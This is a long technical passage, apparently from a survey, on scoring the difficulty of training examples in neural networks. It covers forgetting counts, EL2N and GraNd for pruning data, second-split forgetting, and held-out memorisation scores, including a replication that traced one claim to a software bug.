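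The forgetting count cannot rank examples within the large group that scores zero. *Unifying Dataset Pruning and Distillation for Efficient Large-scale Compression* (2025) reports that the count did poorly at picking very small training sets of easy images, and suggests that this was because all the images in the easiest subsets were tied at zero.

### Do networks forget mislabelled examples more often?

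Toneva and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10. The most forgotten images were ones with changed labels, and none of the relabeled images was unforgettable. In the original CIFAR-100, the 36 most forgotten images all appear more than once under different labels. One picture is labeled both "girl" and "baby", so the network cannot fit both labels.

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) got a very different result in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*. They changed 10% of the labels and measured the probability that a mislabelled example has more forgetting events than a correctly labelled one. It was 0.58 on CIFAR-10, barely better than chance, and 0.30 on CIFAR-100, where mislabelled images tended to have fewer forgetting events. They think the network learns mislabelled images so late that it has little time to forget them, as with S in the invented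 run.

Different training lengths probably explain part of the disagreement. Toneva and colleagues trained for 200 epochs and randomly altered the images throughout, which makes a wrong label harder to memorise. Maini and colleagues stopped after 100 epochs, or earlier if the network had classified the whole training set correctly for five epochs. A high forgetting count may well indicate a wrong label, but an example with a low count can still be mislabelled.

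### Learning times and what they assume

The first epoch at which the network gets an example right is easy to record but depends heavily on luck. It ranks Q level with P because the model happened to give Q's label a probability of 0.55 in epoch 1. The epoch learned for good is the earliest one from which every later prediction is correct. This score separates Q from P but ranks Q level with S, although the model alternated between right and wrong predictions for Q and kept getting S wrong. It is also provisional, since a wrong prediction in one more epoch would change it. Most scores vary less between runs for easy examples than for hard ones, but Kwok and colleagues found the epoch learned for good to be an exception.

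All three scores depend on how often the trainer checks. A trainer who checked only at epochs 1, 3 and 5 would find Q correct every time, with no forgetting events and a learning time of 1. The length of training matters too, because n checks can record at most n/2 forgetting events. Toneva and colleagues found that the ranking on CIFAR-10 was very stable after 75 of the 200 epochs, but that result comes from one network and one training schedule.

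The learning rate matters because large steps move the decision boundary further and flip more of the predictions near it. The choice of optimiser can make learning times useless as a measure of difficulty. When Maini and colleagues trained a network with Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, it learned examples of different difficulty at about the same time. Earlier researchers had reported the same result.

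### Second-split forgetting

Networks learn both mislabelled and rare examples late, so Maini and colleagues designed a score to separate the two. They split a dataset at random into halves A and B. They train a network on A until it classifies every example in A correctly, then continue training it on B alone. The second-split forgetting time of an example in A is the first epoch of training on B from which the network always misclassifies it. A short forgetting time suggests that the example is mislabelled.

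Like AUM, the score relies on similar examples influencing each other's predictions. Training on correctly labelled birds in B soon makes the network forget that a bird in A was labelled "dog". A rare example has little in common with anything in B, so no update pushes its prediction in a particular direction, and the prediction changes only slowly. Maini and colleagues proved a version of this for linear models with far more parameters than examples, assuming that B has no mislabelled or rare examples. In the proof, the model eventually forgets both kinds, but for a period it has forgotten only the mislabelled ones. It does not forget examples that are hard merely because their class has a weak signal.

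Tests on real images support the part of the theory about weak signals. In a mixture of MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, the network learned many correctly labelled CIFAR-10 photographs as slowly as mislabelled images, but it forgot the mislabelled ones much sooner. The evidence on rare examples is less direct, because the test that mixed them with mislabelled examples used synthetic data. A test on a version of CIFAR-100 with subclasses of 32 to 500 images does fit the theory: learning time depended strongly on the size of the subclass, while forgetting time hardly depended on it.

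The next table shows how well several scores identify wrong labels, with 0.5 again meaning chance.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting events | 0.580 | 0.300 |
| Epoch learned for good | 0.740 | 0.700 |
| Share of epochs correct | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| Mean confidence | 0.947 | 0.860 |
| Second-split forgetting time | 0.938 | 0.865 |
| Learning and forgetting times combined | 0.958 | 0.926 |

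In Maini and colleagues' results, mean confidence does better than second-split forgetting on CIFAR-10, and the share of epochs in which an example is classified correctly does better on CIFAR-100. This contradicts their claim that second-split forgetting beats the other scores on every dataset. The better argument for their score is that combining it with learning time gives the best result on both datasets, so the second stage of training must add information.

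The score also works on text. When the team trained BERT on sentences from film reviews, the ones it forgot first included "Lacks depth", which was wrongly labelled positive. But correctly labelled examples can also be forgotten early. A network trained to distinguish horses from aeroplanes soon forgot horses against blue backgrounds and aeroplanes against green ones, because it had been relying on the background.

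The second stage needs a moderate learning rate, because the network learns B without forgetting A if the rate is very small and forgets everything if it is very large. With reasonable settings, forgetting times had a correlation of 0.81 between runs, compared with 0.52 for learning times.

### Do different networks learn in the same order?

A correlation of 0.52 suggests that learning order is partly an accident of the run. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, averaged the accidents out. They trained N networks of the same design and scored each example by its accessibility, the share of networks that classify it correctly, averaged over a set E of epochs:

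accessibility(x, y) = (1/|E|) Σₑ (1/N) Σᵢ 1[fᵢᵉ(x) = y].

Here fᵢᵉ is network i after epoch e, and the bracket equals 1 if its prediction is right and 0 otherwise. Among 27 copies of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, nearly all were right on some images and nearly all were wrong on the others. As training went on, images moved from the second group to the first. If the networks had learned in unrelated orders, about half of them would have been right on any given image halfway through training.

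Accessibility had a correlation of 0.99 between two groups of 13 ResNet-50 networks. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, a much less accurate network. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then learned others. These correlations compare averages over groups of networks, so they do not show that a single run orders examples reliably.

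Networks no longer learned examples in a shared order when Hacohen and colleagues shuffled the labels. The shared order also disappeared on some artificial datasets that networks learn well, such as striped patches that differ in colour and angle. Networks that memorise the same random labels seem to have little else in common. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that they still differ substantially on new inputs.

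The order also doesn't depend on the dataset alone. Hacohen and colleagues trained AdaBoost, an older method that adds up many simple classifiers, on CIFAR-10. Its learning order had a correlation of only 0.35 with that of the neural networks. When they gave AdaBoost much better features from a pretrained network, its accuracy rose but the correlation fell to 0.05, so low accuracy doesn't seem to explain the difference. They leave open why particular examples are easy for neural networks.

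### Learning order in language models

Language models also learn in a similar order across training runs. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, tracked a million tokens of unseen text across five pretraining runs. The models learned frequent tokens earlier and were less likely to forget them. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) found that grammatical patterns appeared in the same order in every run, starting with whether a verb takes an object and ending with relative clauses. Frequency might explain this order as well as complexity does, and the study does not separate the two.

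Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, compared models with different designs and training data on 91 small tasks, such as copying a word, forming a plural or translating and then capitalising. They recorded the first checkpoint at which each model passed a fixed accuracy on each task. The rank correlation between the orders in which models learned the tasks averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The agreement dropped substantially when the threshold was a fraction of each model's best accuracy, because a weak model can reach most of its best score while still doing the task badly. They placed all the tasks that a model never learned together at the end of its order, so part of the agreement may reflect which tasks the models could not learn. The results concern whole skills and do not show that models learn individual training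 texts in the same order.

Researchers have also counted forgetting events during fine-tuning, though on benchmark questions instead of training examples. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 problems and tested eight checkpoints of each. Depending on the model and the benchmark, the models answered between 6.4% and 56.1% of all questions correctly at some checkpoint but wrongly at the last. The highest figures come from GPQA, a set of four-choice science questions. A model that guessed independently at each of eight checkpoints would be right at least once on 90% of such questions, so much of this apparent forgetting may be luck.

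Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, correct for guessing. They take the share of questions that a model got right before a stage of training and wrong after it, and subtract the share expected by chance,

(1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after),

where a is accuracy and k is the number of choices. The first factor estimates the share of lucky guesses before training, and the second is the error rate afterwards. With four choices and an accuracy of 60% both times, chance accounts for 5.3% of the questions. After this correction, forgetting was mostly low to moderate across nearly 30 combinations of models and training methods, with higher values for questions about culture and general knowledge.

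Even after a genuine change from right to wrong, a model may still retain what it learned. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) pretrained models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences generated without some of the grammar's rules. The models quickly stopped producing patterns that followed the removed rules, but their internal representations of those patterns deteriorated only after much longer fine-tuning.

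## Gradient norm and error norm, and their use in discarding data

On CIFAR-10, forgetting counts took about 75 epochs to produce a stable ranking of examples. In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) looked for a score that could be computed after a few epochs. They began by asking how much removing one example from a training step changes the step's effect on the other examples.

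### GraNd

Write gⱼ for the gradient of the loss on training example j. A step of gradient descent changes the parameters by −η Σ gⱼ, summed over the batch. (Paul and colleagues leave out the division by batch size.) If the step is small, the loss on some other example, with gradient g\*, falls by about

η Σ g\*·gⱼ.

Removing example j takes away the term η g\*·gⱼ. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so the size of the change is at most

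η ‖g\*‖ ‖gⱼ‖.

The factor η‖g\*‖ is the same whichever example drops out, which leaves ‖gⱼ‖ to rank the examples by. The GraNd score is the expected value of this norm after t steps of training:

GraNd(x, y) = E ‖∇ℓ(x, y; w_t)‖.

The expectation is over random starting points and batch orders. Paul and colleagues estimated it from ten runs, because scores from a single run were too noisy for pruning to work well.

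The bound guarantees that an example with a small gradient has little effect on the step, but an example with a large gradient may also have little effect, because its gradient can be at right angles to g\* or cancel against others. The bound also does not account for the sign of the effect, so a mislabelled example can score high.

### EL2N

GraNd needs a separate gradient for every example, over all the network's parameters. Paul and colleagues found a cheaper substitute by writing the gradient in terms of the logits:

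g = Σ (p_k − y_k) ψ_k, summed over the classes k.

Here p_k is the predicted probability of class k, y_k is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others, and ψ_k is the gradient of logit k with respect to the parameters. If the ψ_k are at right angles to one another and all have length L, then ‖g‖ = L‖p − y‖. Dropping the constant L gives

EL2N(x, y) = E ‖p − y‖,

the expected length of the vector of prediction errors. It needs no gradients at all.

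The approximation assumes that logit gradients are orthogonal and have the same length for every class and example. Earlier measurements showed that the average logit gradients of different classes stay nearly orthogonal throughout training. Paul and colleagues judge from their own experiments that the approximation becomes accurate after a few epochs.

Despite its derivation, EL2N is a function of the predicted probabilities, like loss and margin. With two classes it equals √2(1 − p), so at any given point in training it ranks examples as loss does. With three classes it can rank examples as margin does when loss gives the opposite order, as happens with the two predictions used earlier to compare them. With the recorded label first, (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) has an EL2N of 0.735 and (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) has 0.745, because errors concentrated on one wrong class make a longer vector than errors spread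 over two. EL2N also never exceeds √2, whereas the loss on a confidently wrong prediction has no upper limit.

For the four invented examples, a single run gives these scores:

| Example | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (typical) | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Q (borderline) | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| R (atypical) | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| S (mislabelled) | 1.27 | 1.20 | 0.57 |

Q and R swap ranks at epoch 3, so discarding the easier half at epoch 2 removes P and Q, while discarding it at epoch 5 removes P and R. Either choice keeps the mislabelled example. One way to avoid choosing a single epoch is to rescore the examples throughout training. *Pruning DNA Sequence* (2026) recomputes EL2N at the end of every epoch while training models on DNA. At matched data savings, EL2N gave slightly worse results than the paper's own criterion at nearly every point.

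### Variance of gradients

Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker (2020), in *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients*, instead use the gradient of one logit with respect to the input pixels. They measure how much this gradient varies across several checkpoints at each pixel, average over the pixels, and standardise the result within each class. The logit can be that of the predicted class, so the score doesn't need a label.

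The score's meaning reverses during training. When Agarwal and colleagues used checkpoints from the last three epochs, the images with the highest scores had the highest error rates on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. With checkpoints from the first three epochs, high-scoring images had lower error rates, because the network was still learning the easy ones. Anyone who computes the score early and takes high values to mean hard examples will therefore get the ranking backwards.

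### Pruning experiments

Paul and colleagues tested GraNd and EL2N by deleting the lowest-scoring images and training new networks on the rest. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, a larger ten-class collection with 180,000 training images in their set-up. When they used EL2N scores from early in training (epoch 20 of 200 in the main comparison), they could delete half of CIFAR-10 and accuracy rose slightly. They could delete a quarter of CIFAR-100, for which they report no loss of accuracy in one passage and a 1% loss in another. Variants of the scores that ignored the label did not do significantly better than deleting images at random.

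These experiments saved no computation by themselves. The new networks took as many steps on the pruned data as on the full data, and ten scoring runs of 20 epochs add up to one full run of 200. The savings come from reusing the scores. VGG13, an older network design, did equally well whether the data was pruned with its own scores or with ResNet18's. Scores averaged over nine networks left over from a search for good training settings worked as well as scores computed specifically for pruning.

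Paul and colleagues conclude that the ranking is a property of the dataset and not of the network. Their evidence does not fully support this, because they compared only convolutional networks, and the results of Baldock and colleagues suggest that a fully connected network could rank the images differently.

Leaving out the highest-scoring images can improve accuracy. Paul and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 by EL2N at epoch 10 and trained on a window containing 40% of the images, which they moved from the easy end of the ranking towards the hard end. Accuracy rose until the window included the top of the ranking. The best window left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images, or 1% of the dataset. Such images tend to be blurred, taken from strange angles or set against unexpected backgrounds. When the team randomised 10% of the labels, the best window left out more of the top-scoring images.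 But when they kept half of the clean dataset instead of 40%, leaving out the top images no longer helped. They suggest using a validation set to choose both ends of the window.

With enough label noise, keeping the hardest examples severely reduces accuracy. Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, corrupted many labels and then removed the easiest examples first, ranked by EL2N or by forgetting counts. Accuracy collapsed because the mislabelled examples had some of the highest scores and so were kept until the end. When they reversed the order and removed the hardest examples first, accuracy initially rose. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, reversed EL2N did about as well as an ideal ranking that removes the mislabelled examples before any others.

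### The replication of GraNd at initialisation

The original 2021 version of *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* reported, more surprisingly, that data could be pruned using GraNd scores from untrained networks, averaged over several random starting points. It said this worked significantly better than random pruning and was sometimes competitive with training on all the data. Reviewers were sceptical. Andreas Kirsch suggested during a talk by the paper's senior author that such a score would correlate with the norm of the input, meaning the length of the vector of pixel values.

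A linear classifier shows why. With logits Wx, the gradient for row k of W is (p_k − y_k)x, so the norm of the whole gradient is

‖p − y‖ ‖x‖.

Before training, the network gives each of C classes a probability of about 1/C. The error norm ‖p − y‖ is then about √(1 − 1/C) for every example, whatever its label, so the gradient norm ranks examples almost entirely by ‖x‖. For photographs with normalised pixels, ‖x‖ mainly measures how far the colours are from the dataset's average, which has little to do with difficulty.

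Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, reran the CIFAR-10 experiments with an updated copy of the original code and with a separate program that trains a modified ResNet-18 in 12 epochs. Kirsch reproduced most of the results. Pruning by EL2N scores from epoch 20, or from epoch 1 in the 12-epoch schedule, worked as well as reported, and pruning by GraNd scores from the same epochs worked about as well. EL2N, GraNd and forgetting counts also correlated strongly with one another.

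With the original code, pruning by GraNd at initialisation did no better than random pruning, and with the fast program it did worse. The scores at initialisation correlated strongly with the input norm, as Kirsch had suspected, and hardly at all with the scores from trained networks. Pruning by the input norm also did no better than random pruning. If the original claim had been true, practitioners could have pruned data with almost no computation.

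The cause was a bug in Flax, the software library that Paul and colleagues had used. When their program tried to load the network saved at step 0, Flax treated the 0 as a missing step number and loaded the latest saved network instead, so the "untrained" scores came from trained networks. Flax's developers had fixed the bug in April 2021, but Paul and colleagues did not know about it and had not rerun their experiments. They could still reproduce their original numbers with an old software image. They have since published a corrected version that withdraws the claim, but its discussion still includes a remark that pruning sometimes works even at initialisation.

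### Whether to keep hard or easy examples

Paul and colleagues deleted easy images from full-sized datasets. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) showed in *Beyond neural scaling laws* that this is the wrong choice when the dataset is small. They analysed a linear classifier that learns from P random N-dimensional inputs labelled by a "teacher", another linear classifier. Examples closer to the teacher's boundary are harder. Keeping the hardest examples gives a lower error than keeping a random subset when P/N is large, but a higher error when P/N is small, in which case keeping the easiest examples is better.

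A learner with little data needs easy examples to find roughly where the boundary is. Hard examples refine that estimate, so they help only once the rough position is known. Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch when they pruned CIFAR-10 by EL2N at different starting sizes. They suggest that earlier studies missed it because they always started from large datasets.

Error usually falls as a power of the dataset's size, so going from 3% to 2% might take ten times as much data. In the theory, error can instead fall exponentially with the number of examples kept, if one keeps only the hardest examples and keeps a smaller share of the dataset as it grows. This requires a nearly perfect difficulty score. If the boundary used for scoring is 10° off the true one, keeping less than 24% of the examples has no benefit with unlimited data. At 20° off, the limit is 46%.

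Sorscher and colleagues compared eight existing scores on ImageNet and found that only a few could remove 20% of the images without loss of accuracy. Every score also made the class sizes more unequal, which lowered accuracy until the researchers restored some of the balance. *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning* (2025) reports that, on synthetic data, a method meant to select difficult examples mostly selected ones that the model classified correctly and that were far from the decision boundary. On language tasks, the method's selections overlapped with those of another difficulty-based method about as much as expected by chance.

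In later theory, whether to keep easy or hard examples depends on the quality of the labels as well as the amount of data. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, proved for a similar linear model with plentiful data that keeping hard examples is best if the labels come from an accurate source, and keeping easy ones is best if the source is poor but the pruning direction is excellent. They also used an image classifier both to label ImageNet photographs and to select among them. Keeping easy examples worked better when the classifier had been trained on 160,000 images, and keeping hard examples worked better when it had been trained on 1.2 million.

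Dohmatob and colleagues also apply the theory to language models, less convincingly. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B, a 2024 model, on 1,000 selected problems gave 56.7% on a mathematics competition, AIME 2024, against 53.3% for the full pool of 59,000. On the hardest questions of this kind, more data helped, and accuracy rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million. They say that the model was already strong on average questions and weak on hard ones, so only the hard ones needed more data. But AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so the first difference amounts to one question. In the second comparison, the larger training sets differed in source as well as size.

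Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, derives the exact best selection for a linear classifier trained with squared error on P examples with N dimensions and noise-free labels. If P is much larger than N and the true boundary is available for scoring, the best selection keeps only about 2N examples, in two thin bands close to the boundary but not touching it. The error is then about 0.23 N/P, compared with 0.27 N/P for keeping the hardest examples and an error proportional to √(N/P) for training on everything. With a thousand examples per dimension, the formulas give errors of roughly 0.02% for the best selection and 0.8% for the full data. When P is much smaller than N, the best selection is the easiest 54% of the examples, and if the direction used for scoring is uninformative, it is best to keep them all.

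### Why scores fail when little data is kept

EL2N does very badly under heavy pruning, which none of this theory would lead one to expect. In *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18 on subsets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 pruned by several methods. Training on the full datasets gave accuracies of 95.3% and 78.9%, respectively.

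| Share removed | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, EL2N | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, EL2N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94.4% | 95.4% | 75.2% | 77.1% |
| 50% | 93.2% | 95.2% | 71.7% | 69.0% |
| 70% | 90.5% | 91.6% | 64.9% | 34.6% |
| 80% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 59.2% | 19.5% |
| 90% | 83.7% | 38.7% | 45.1% | 8.9% |

EL2N gains one or two points under light pruning and loses up to 45 under heavy pruning. Freese and Theunissen found the same pattern with EL2N and forgetting counts. When they kept very few examples, those scored as least important made better training data than those scored as most important, and a random selection beat both. They argue that an easy example is redundant only while the dataset contains others like it. A score computed on the full dataset does not change as those others are removed.

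Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, proved that some failure of this kind is unavoidable. Their theorems cover any method that gives each example a score and keeps the share r with the best scores. They assume that

- the score is a fixed, continuous function of the input and label, without large groups of ties;
- training finds the parameters with the lowest loss on the examples kept;
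- the number of examples n grows without limit, while r and the size of the model stay fixed.

Under these conditions, the distribution of the retained data approaches the original distribution restricted to the region where scores are good enough. Everything outside that region is missing, however large n becomes. A pruning method is "valid" if the trained model's expected loss still approaches the lowest the model can reach. Random pruning is always valid because it leaves the distribution unchanged.

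The main theorem concerns two-class problems in which some inputs can have either label. If the score depends on the label, as GraNd and EL2N do, and the model is flexible enough, then the method is not valid for any share r at or below some threshold r₀. The gap in expected loss remains even with unlimited data.

The proof shows that no parameters minimise both the loss on the retained data and the true expected loss. For example, if inputs have label 1 in 90% of cases, an ideal model gives label 1 a probability of 0.9. Under that model, the examples labelled 1 have an EL2N of 0.14 and those labelled 0 have an EL2N of 1.27. If the threshold lies between these values, pruning keeps only the examples labelled 0, and a flexible model trained on them will predict 0 for inputs that are usually labelled 1. Ayed and Hayou show this in a logistic regression with two-dimensional inputs, where the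 two classes had swapped positions after pruning by GraNd to 20% of the data.

Another of their theorems shows that for any score, there is some dataset on which heavy pruning does worse than random selection. It does not assume that the model is flexible or that the score depends on the label. The construction starts with two examples that no single parameter setting fits best at once, where the score ranks the first above the second. Most of the dataset is close to the second example, and a few examples are close to the first. When r is small enough, pruning keeps only examples like the first, so the model fits those and does badly on nearly everything else.

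Both theorems are consistent with the results in favour of hard examples, which assume noise-free labels and linear models. When labels are noise-free, pruning cannot reverse the majority label. A linear model has to extend the boundary it learns to the rest of the input space, whereas a flexible network can predict anything in a region from which it has seen no examples. In their experiments, Ayed and Hayou found that GraNd beat the usual power law on noise-free linear data but did poorly on nonlinear and noisy data when they kept little of it.

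The theorems do not specify how large r₀ is, and "flexible enough" could mean an unrealistically large network. They also do not cover the common case in which the model grows with the dataset. Experiments still suggest that the problem occurs in practice. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, GraNd and two other scores did worse than random selection when Ayed and Hayou kept less than about 30% of the images.

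Their remedy is to fill part of the kept set with random picks from the rejected examples, weighted to represent all of them. If one keeps 20% of the data and chooses a tenth of that at random, each random pick counts 41 times as much as an example chosen by score. The weighted loss is then correct on average, which makes the method valid, but it is still not guaranteed to beat random pruning. In the logistic regression, the corrected GraNd needed one-third to one-half as much data as random selection at moderate levels of pruning, but did worse when only 10% of the data remained.

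Cho and colleagues mix in easy examples without such weights. Their score multiplies an example's average error, 1 − p, by the standard deviation of p over a few epochs. They draw the training set at random, with probabilities that increasingly favour easy images as more data is removed. With 90% of CIFAR-10 removed, this method reached 87.1% accuracy, compared with 83.7% for random selection. Selecting by the same score without the sampling step reached only 55.0%, so the improvement over random selection depends on including easy images.

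## Held-out accuracy, memorisation and prediction depth

Most of the scores described so far are computed on examples the network is training on, and with enough epochs a network can fit almost any label, right or wrong. Holding an example out avoids this problem. If networks trained only on the other examples predict its label, the label follows from patterns in the rest of the data.

### The consistency score

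Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, turned this idea into a score. For an example (x, y) and training sets of size n, they define

C_n(x, y) = E_D [ P( f(x; D∖{(x, y)}) = y ) ].

D is a random training set of n examples, D∖{(x, y)} is D without the example (x, y), and f(x; D) is the prediction for x by a network trained on D. The consistency score averages C_n over different sizes n, and a high score means an easy example. The example's expected error is 1 − C_n, and Zhu and colleagues base their formal definition of difficulty on a similar average.

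C_n normally rises with n, but not for every example. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks trained on 90% of the data still did worse than chance on some of the lowest-scoring images. More data made the networks more likely to misclassify ambiguous images. Jiang and colleagues compare this to children who start saying "goed" once they have heard enough regular verbs.

### Memorisation

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, compares held-out accuracy with accuracy on the same example when it is in the training set S:

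mem(i) = P[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, h trained on S] − P[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, h trained on S without i].

Averaged over a dataset, this difference equals, in expectation, the gap between accuracy on the training set and accuracy on new data.

To work out one value, suppose that someone trains 4,000 networks, each on a random 70% of a dataset that contains R, the atypical example. About 2,800 of the networks train on R and 1,200 do not. If 2,744 of the first group and 300 of the second classify R correctly, its memorisation is

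2,744/2,800 − 300/1,200 = 0.98 − 0.25 = 0.73.

The table adds invented figures for the other three examples.

| Example | Correct when in training | Correct when held out | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (typical) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Q (borderline) | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| R (atypical) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| S (mislabelled) | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.92 |

Feldman and Zhang (2020) point out in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that an example's memorisation is usually close to one minus its held-out accuracy, because networks fit nearly all their training examples. The two scores differ when networks fail to fit an example. If networks classify an extremely hard example correctly 5% of the time after training on it and 2% of the time otherwise, its memorisation is only 0.03, while one minus its held-out accuracy is 0.98.

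### The cost in training runs

Computing memorisation directly means retraining many times without each example in turn. For n examples and a standard error of σ, that takes about n/σ² runs, or five million for 50,000 examples and a standard error of 0.1. Feldman and Zhang reduced the number of runs by training on random subsets, as in the calculation for R, so that every network contributes to the estimate for every example. They used 4,000 runs each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) computed the original score for 150 CIFAR-100 images and found that the estimates followed it closely.

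Jiang and colleagues used the same method for the consistency score. They trained 2,000 networks at each of nine subset sizes, from 10% to 90% of the data, for a total of 18,000 runs on one dataset. For ImageNet they had the resources for only the 70% size, with 2,000 runs.

Another shortcut missed most memorised images. Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its internal representation of each image, and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. This was 720 times faster, but it found 38 images with memorisation above 0.25, compared with 18,099 for full networks. In that representation, the memorised images were already near others of their class, so leaving them out when retraining the last layer made little difference.

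Scores from a single ordinary run do much better. On CIFAR-10, the probability the model gave the label, averaged since the start of training, reached a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the consistency score, while distances between images in pixel space never got above about 0.15. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* uses the epoch at which an example is learned for good as a substitute for memorisation, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses the mean loss over all epochs.

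It is not obvious that a score measured on training examples should predict held-out accuracy. Jiang and colleagues suggest that similar examples push the parameters in similar directions, so the network learns them quickly. Scores averaged from epoch 1 also include the period before the network fits individual labels, when a training example is much like a held-out one.

### The long-tail argument

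Feldman argues that stopping networks from memorising mislabelled examples can raise their error. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of different species seen from different angles. A few subpopulations are common, and the rest form a long tail of rare ones.

A dataset of n examples will contain some subpopulations only once. The label of such an example may be impossible to infer from the other examples, so the learner can fit it only by memorising it. If the subpopulation makes up a share α of all data, memorising the label improves accuracy on that share. The gain is worthwhile when α is around 1/n, as it is for many subpopulations, but negligible when α is far smaller and the example is effectively an outlier. A single example is not enough to distinguish these cases, so a learner has to memorise both kinds to get the gain from the first.

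Feldman's theorem puts a price on refusing:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons not fitted),

where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

A subpopulation with frequency α appears exactly once among n examples with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. Feldman considers 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. In this case, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are singletons. A learner that guesses the singletons' labels among ten equally common classes gets nine-tenths of them wrong, which adds 0.9 × 0.17 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points, to a lowest possible error of about 15%.

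By the same argument, a learner should fit a singleton's recorded label as long as that label is the most likely one, even though some of these labels will be wrong. But if a mislabelled example has many correctly labelled neighbours, the learner can infer the right label from them, so memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and may do harm.

Singletons from useful subpopulations and worthless outliers both have low held-out accuracy, and within Feldman's model no score computed from the same data can separate them. Discarding the hardest examples therefore helps only if enough of them are worthless. Jiang and colleagues found this pattern on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Accuracy rose at first as they removed the images with the lowest consistency scores, because most of these were mislabelled. It fell after about 10,000 images, when they began to remove rare but correctly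 labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer wrong labels, removing the lowest-scoring images was no better than removing images at random.

The theorem assumes that a learner cannot predict well on a subpopulation before seeing a member of it. Pretraining on other data may already let a model do so, which would weaken the case for memorising. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* says it is unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to typical datasets.

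### Evidence for and against

Feldman and Zhang tested the argument on real images. About 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. So the memorised images contributed slightly more to test accuracy than randomly chosen ones.

Their better evidence comes from estimating the influence of each training image on each test image, meaning how much including the training image changes the probability of a correct prediction on the test image. On CIFAR-100, they found 1,015 pairs from the same class in which the training image had memorisation of at least 0.25 and influence of at least 0.15. These pairs involved 888 test images, 774 of which depended on just one training image, as the long-tail argument predicts. Removing the training images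 in the pairs lowered accuracy on the 888 test images from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounted for almost all of the drop in overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%.

Among these pairs, those with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or images from the same set of photographs. Fewer than a fifth of the influences were that high, but in those cases the network benefited from a flaw in the test set rather than from learning about a rare kind of object.

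*Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) scores ImageNet images by self-influence, an estimate of how much an image affects the network's loss on that same image. Removing the easy images, those with low self-influence, hurt a ResNet-50 more than removing those with high self-influence, so typical images are not simply redundant. This result does not directly contradict Feldman and Zhang, who used a different score and compared memorised images with random ones. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proposes that memorised rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of their features.

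A more basic objection is that the memorisation score may not measure memorisation. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, gave every training image an arbitrary extra label and trained an added output layer to predict it from the network's internal representation. The layer can predict these labels only if the representation identifies individual images. On CIFAR-100, the layer's accuracy on each image correlated at just 0.08 with Feldman and Zhang's scores, although repeated estimates of that accuracy agreed well, at about 0.9.

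Becker and colleagues conclude that Feldman's memorisation score measures generalisation, meaning whether a network can predict an example's label from the rest of the data. Two near-identical images that resemble nothing else would both get low scores, even if the network memorised them. This is a fair criticism of the name, but it hardly matters for ranking examples by difficulty, where the aim is to measure held-out predictability.

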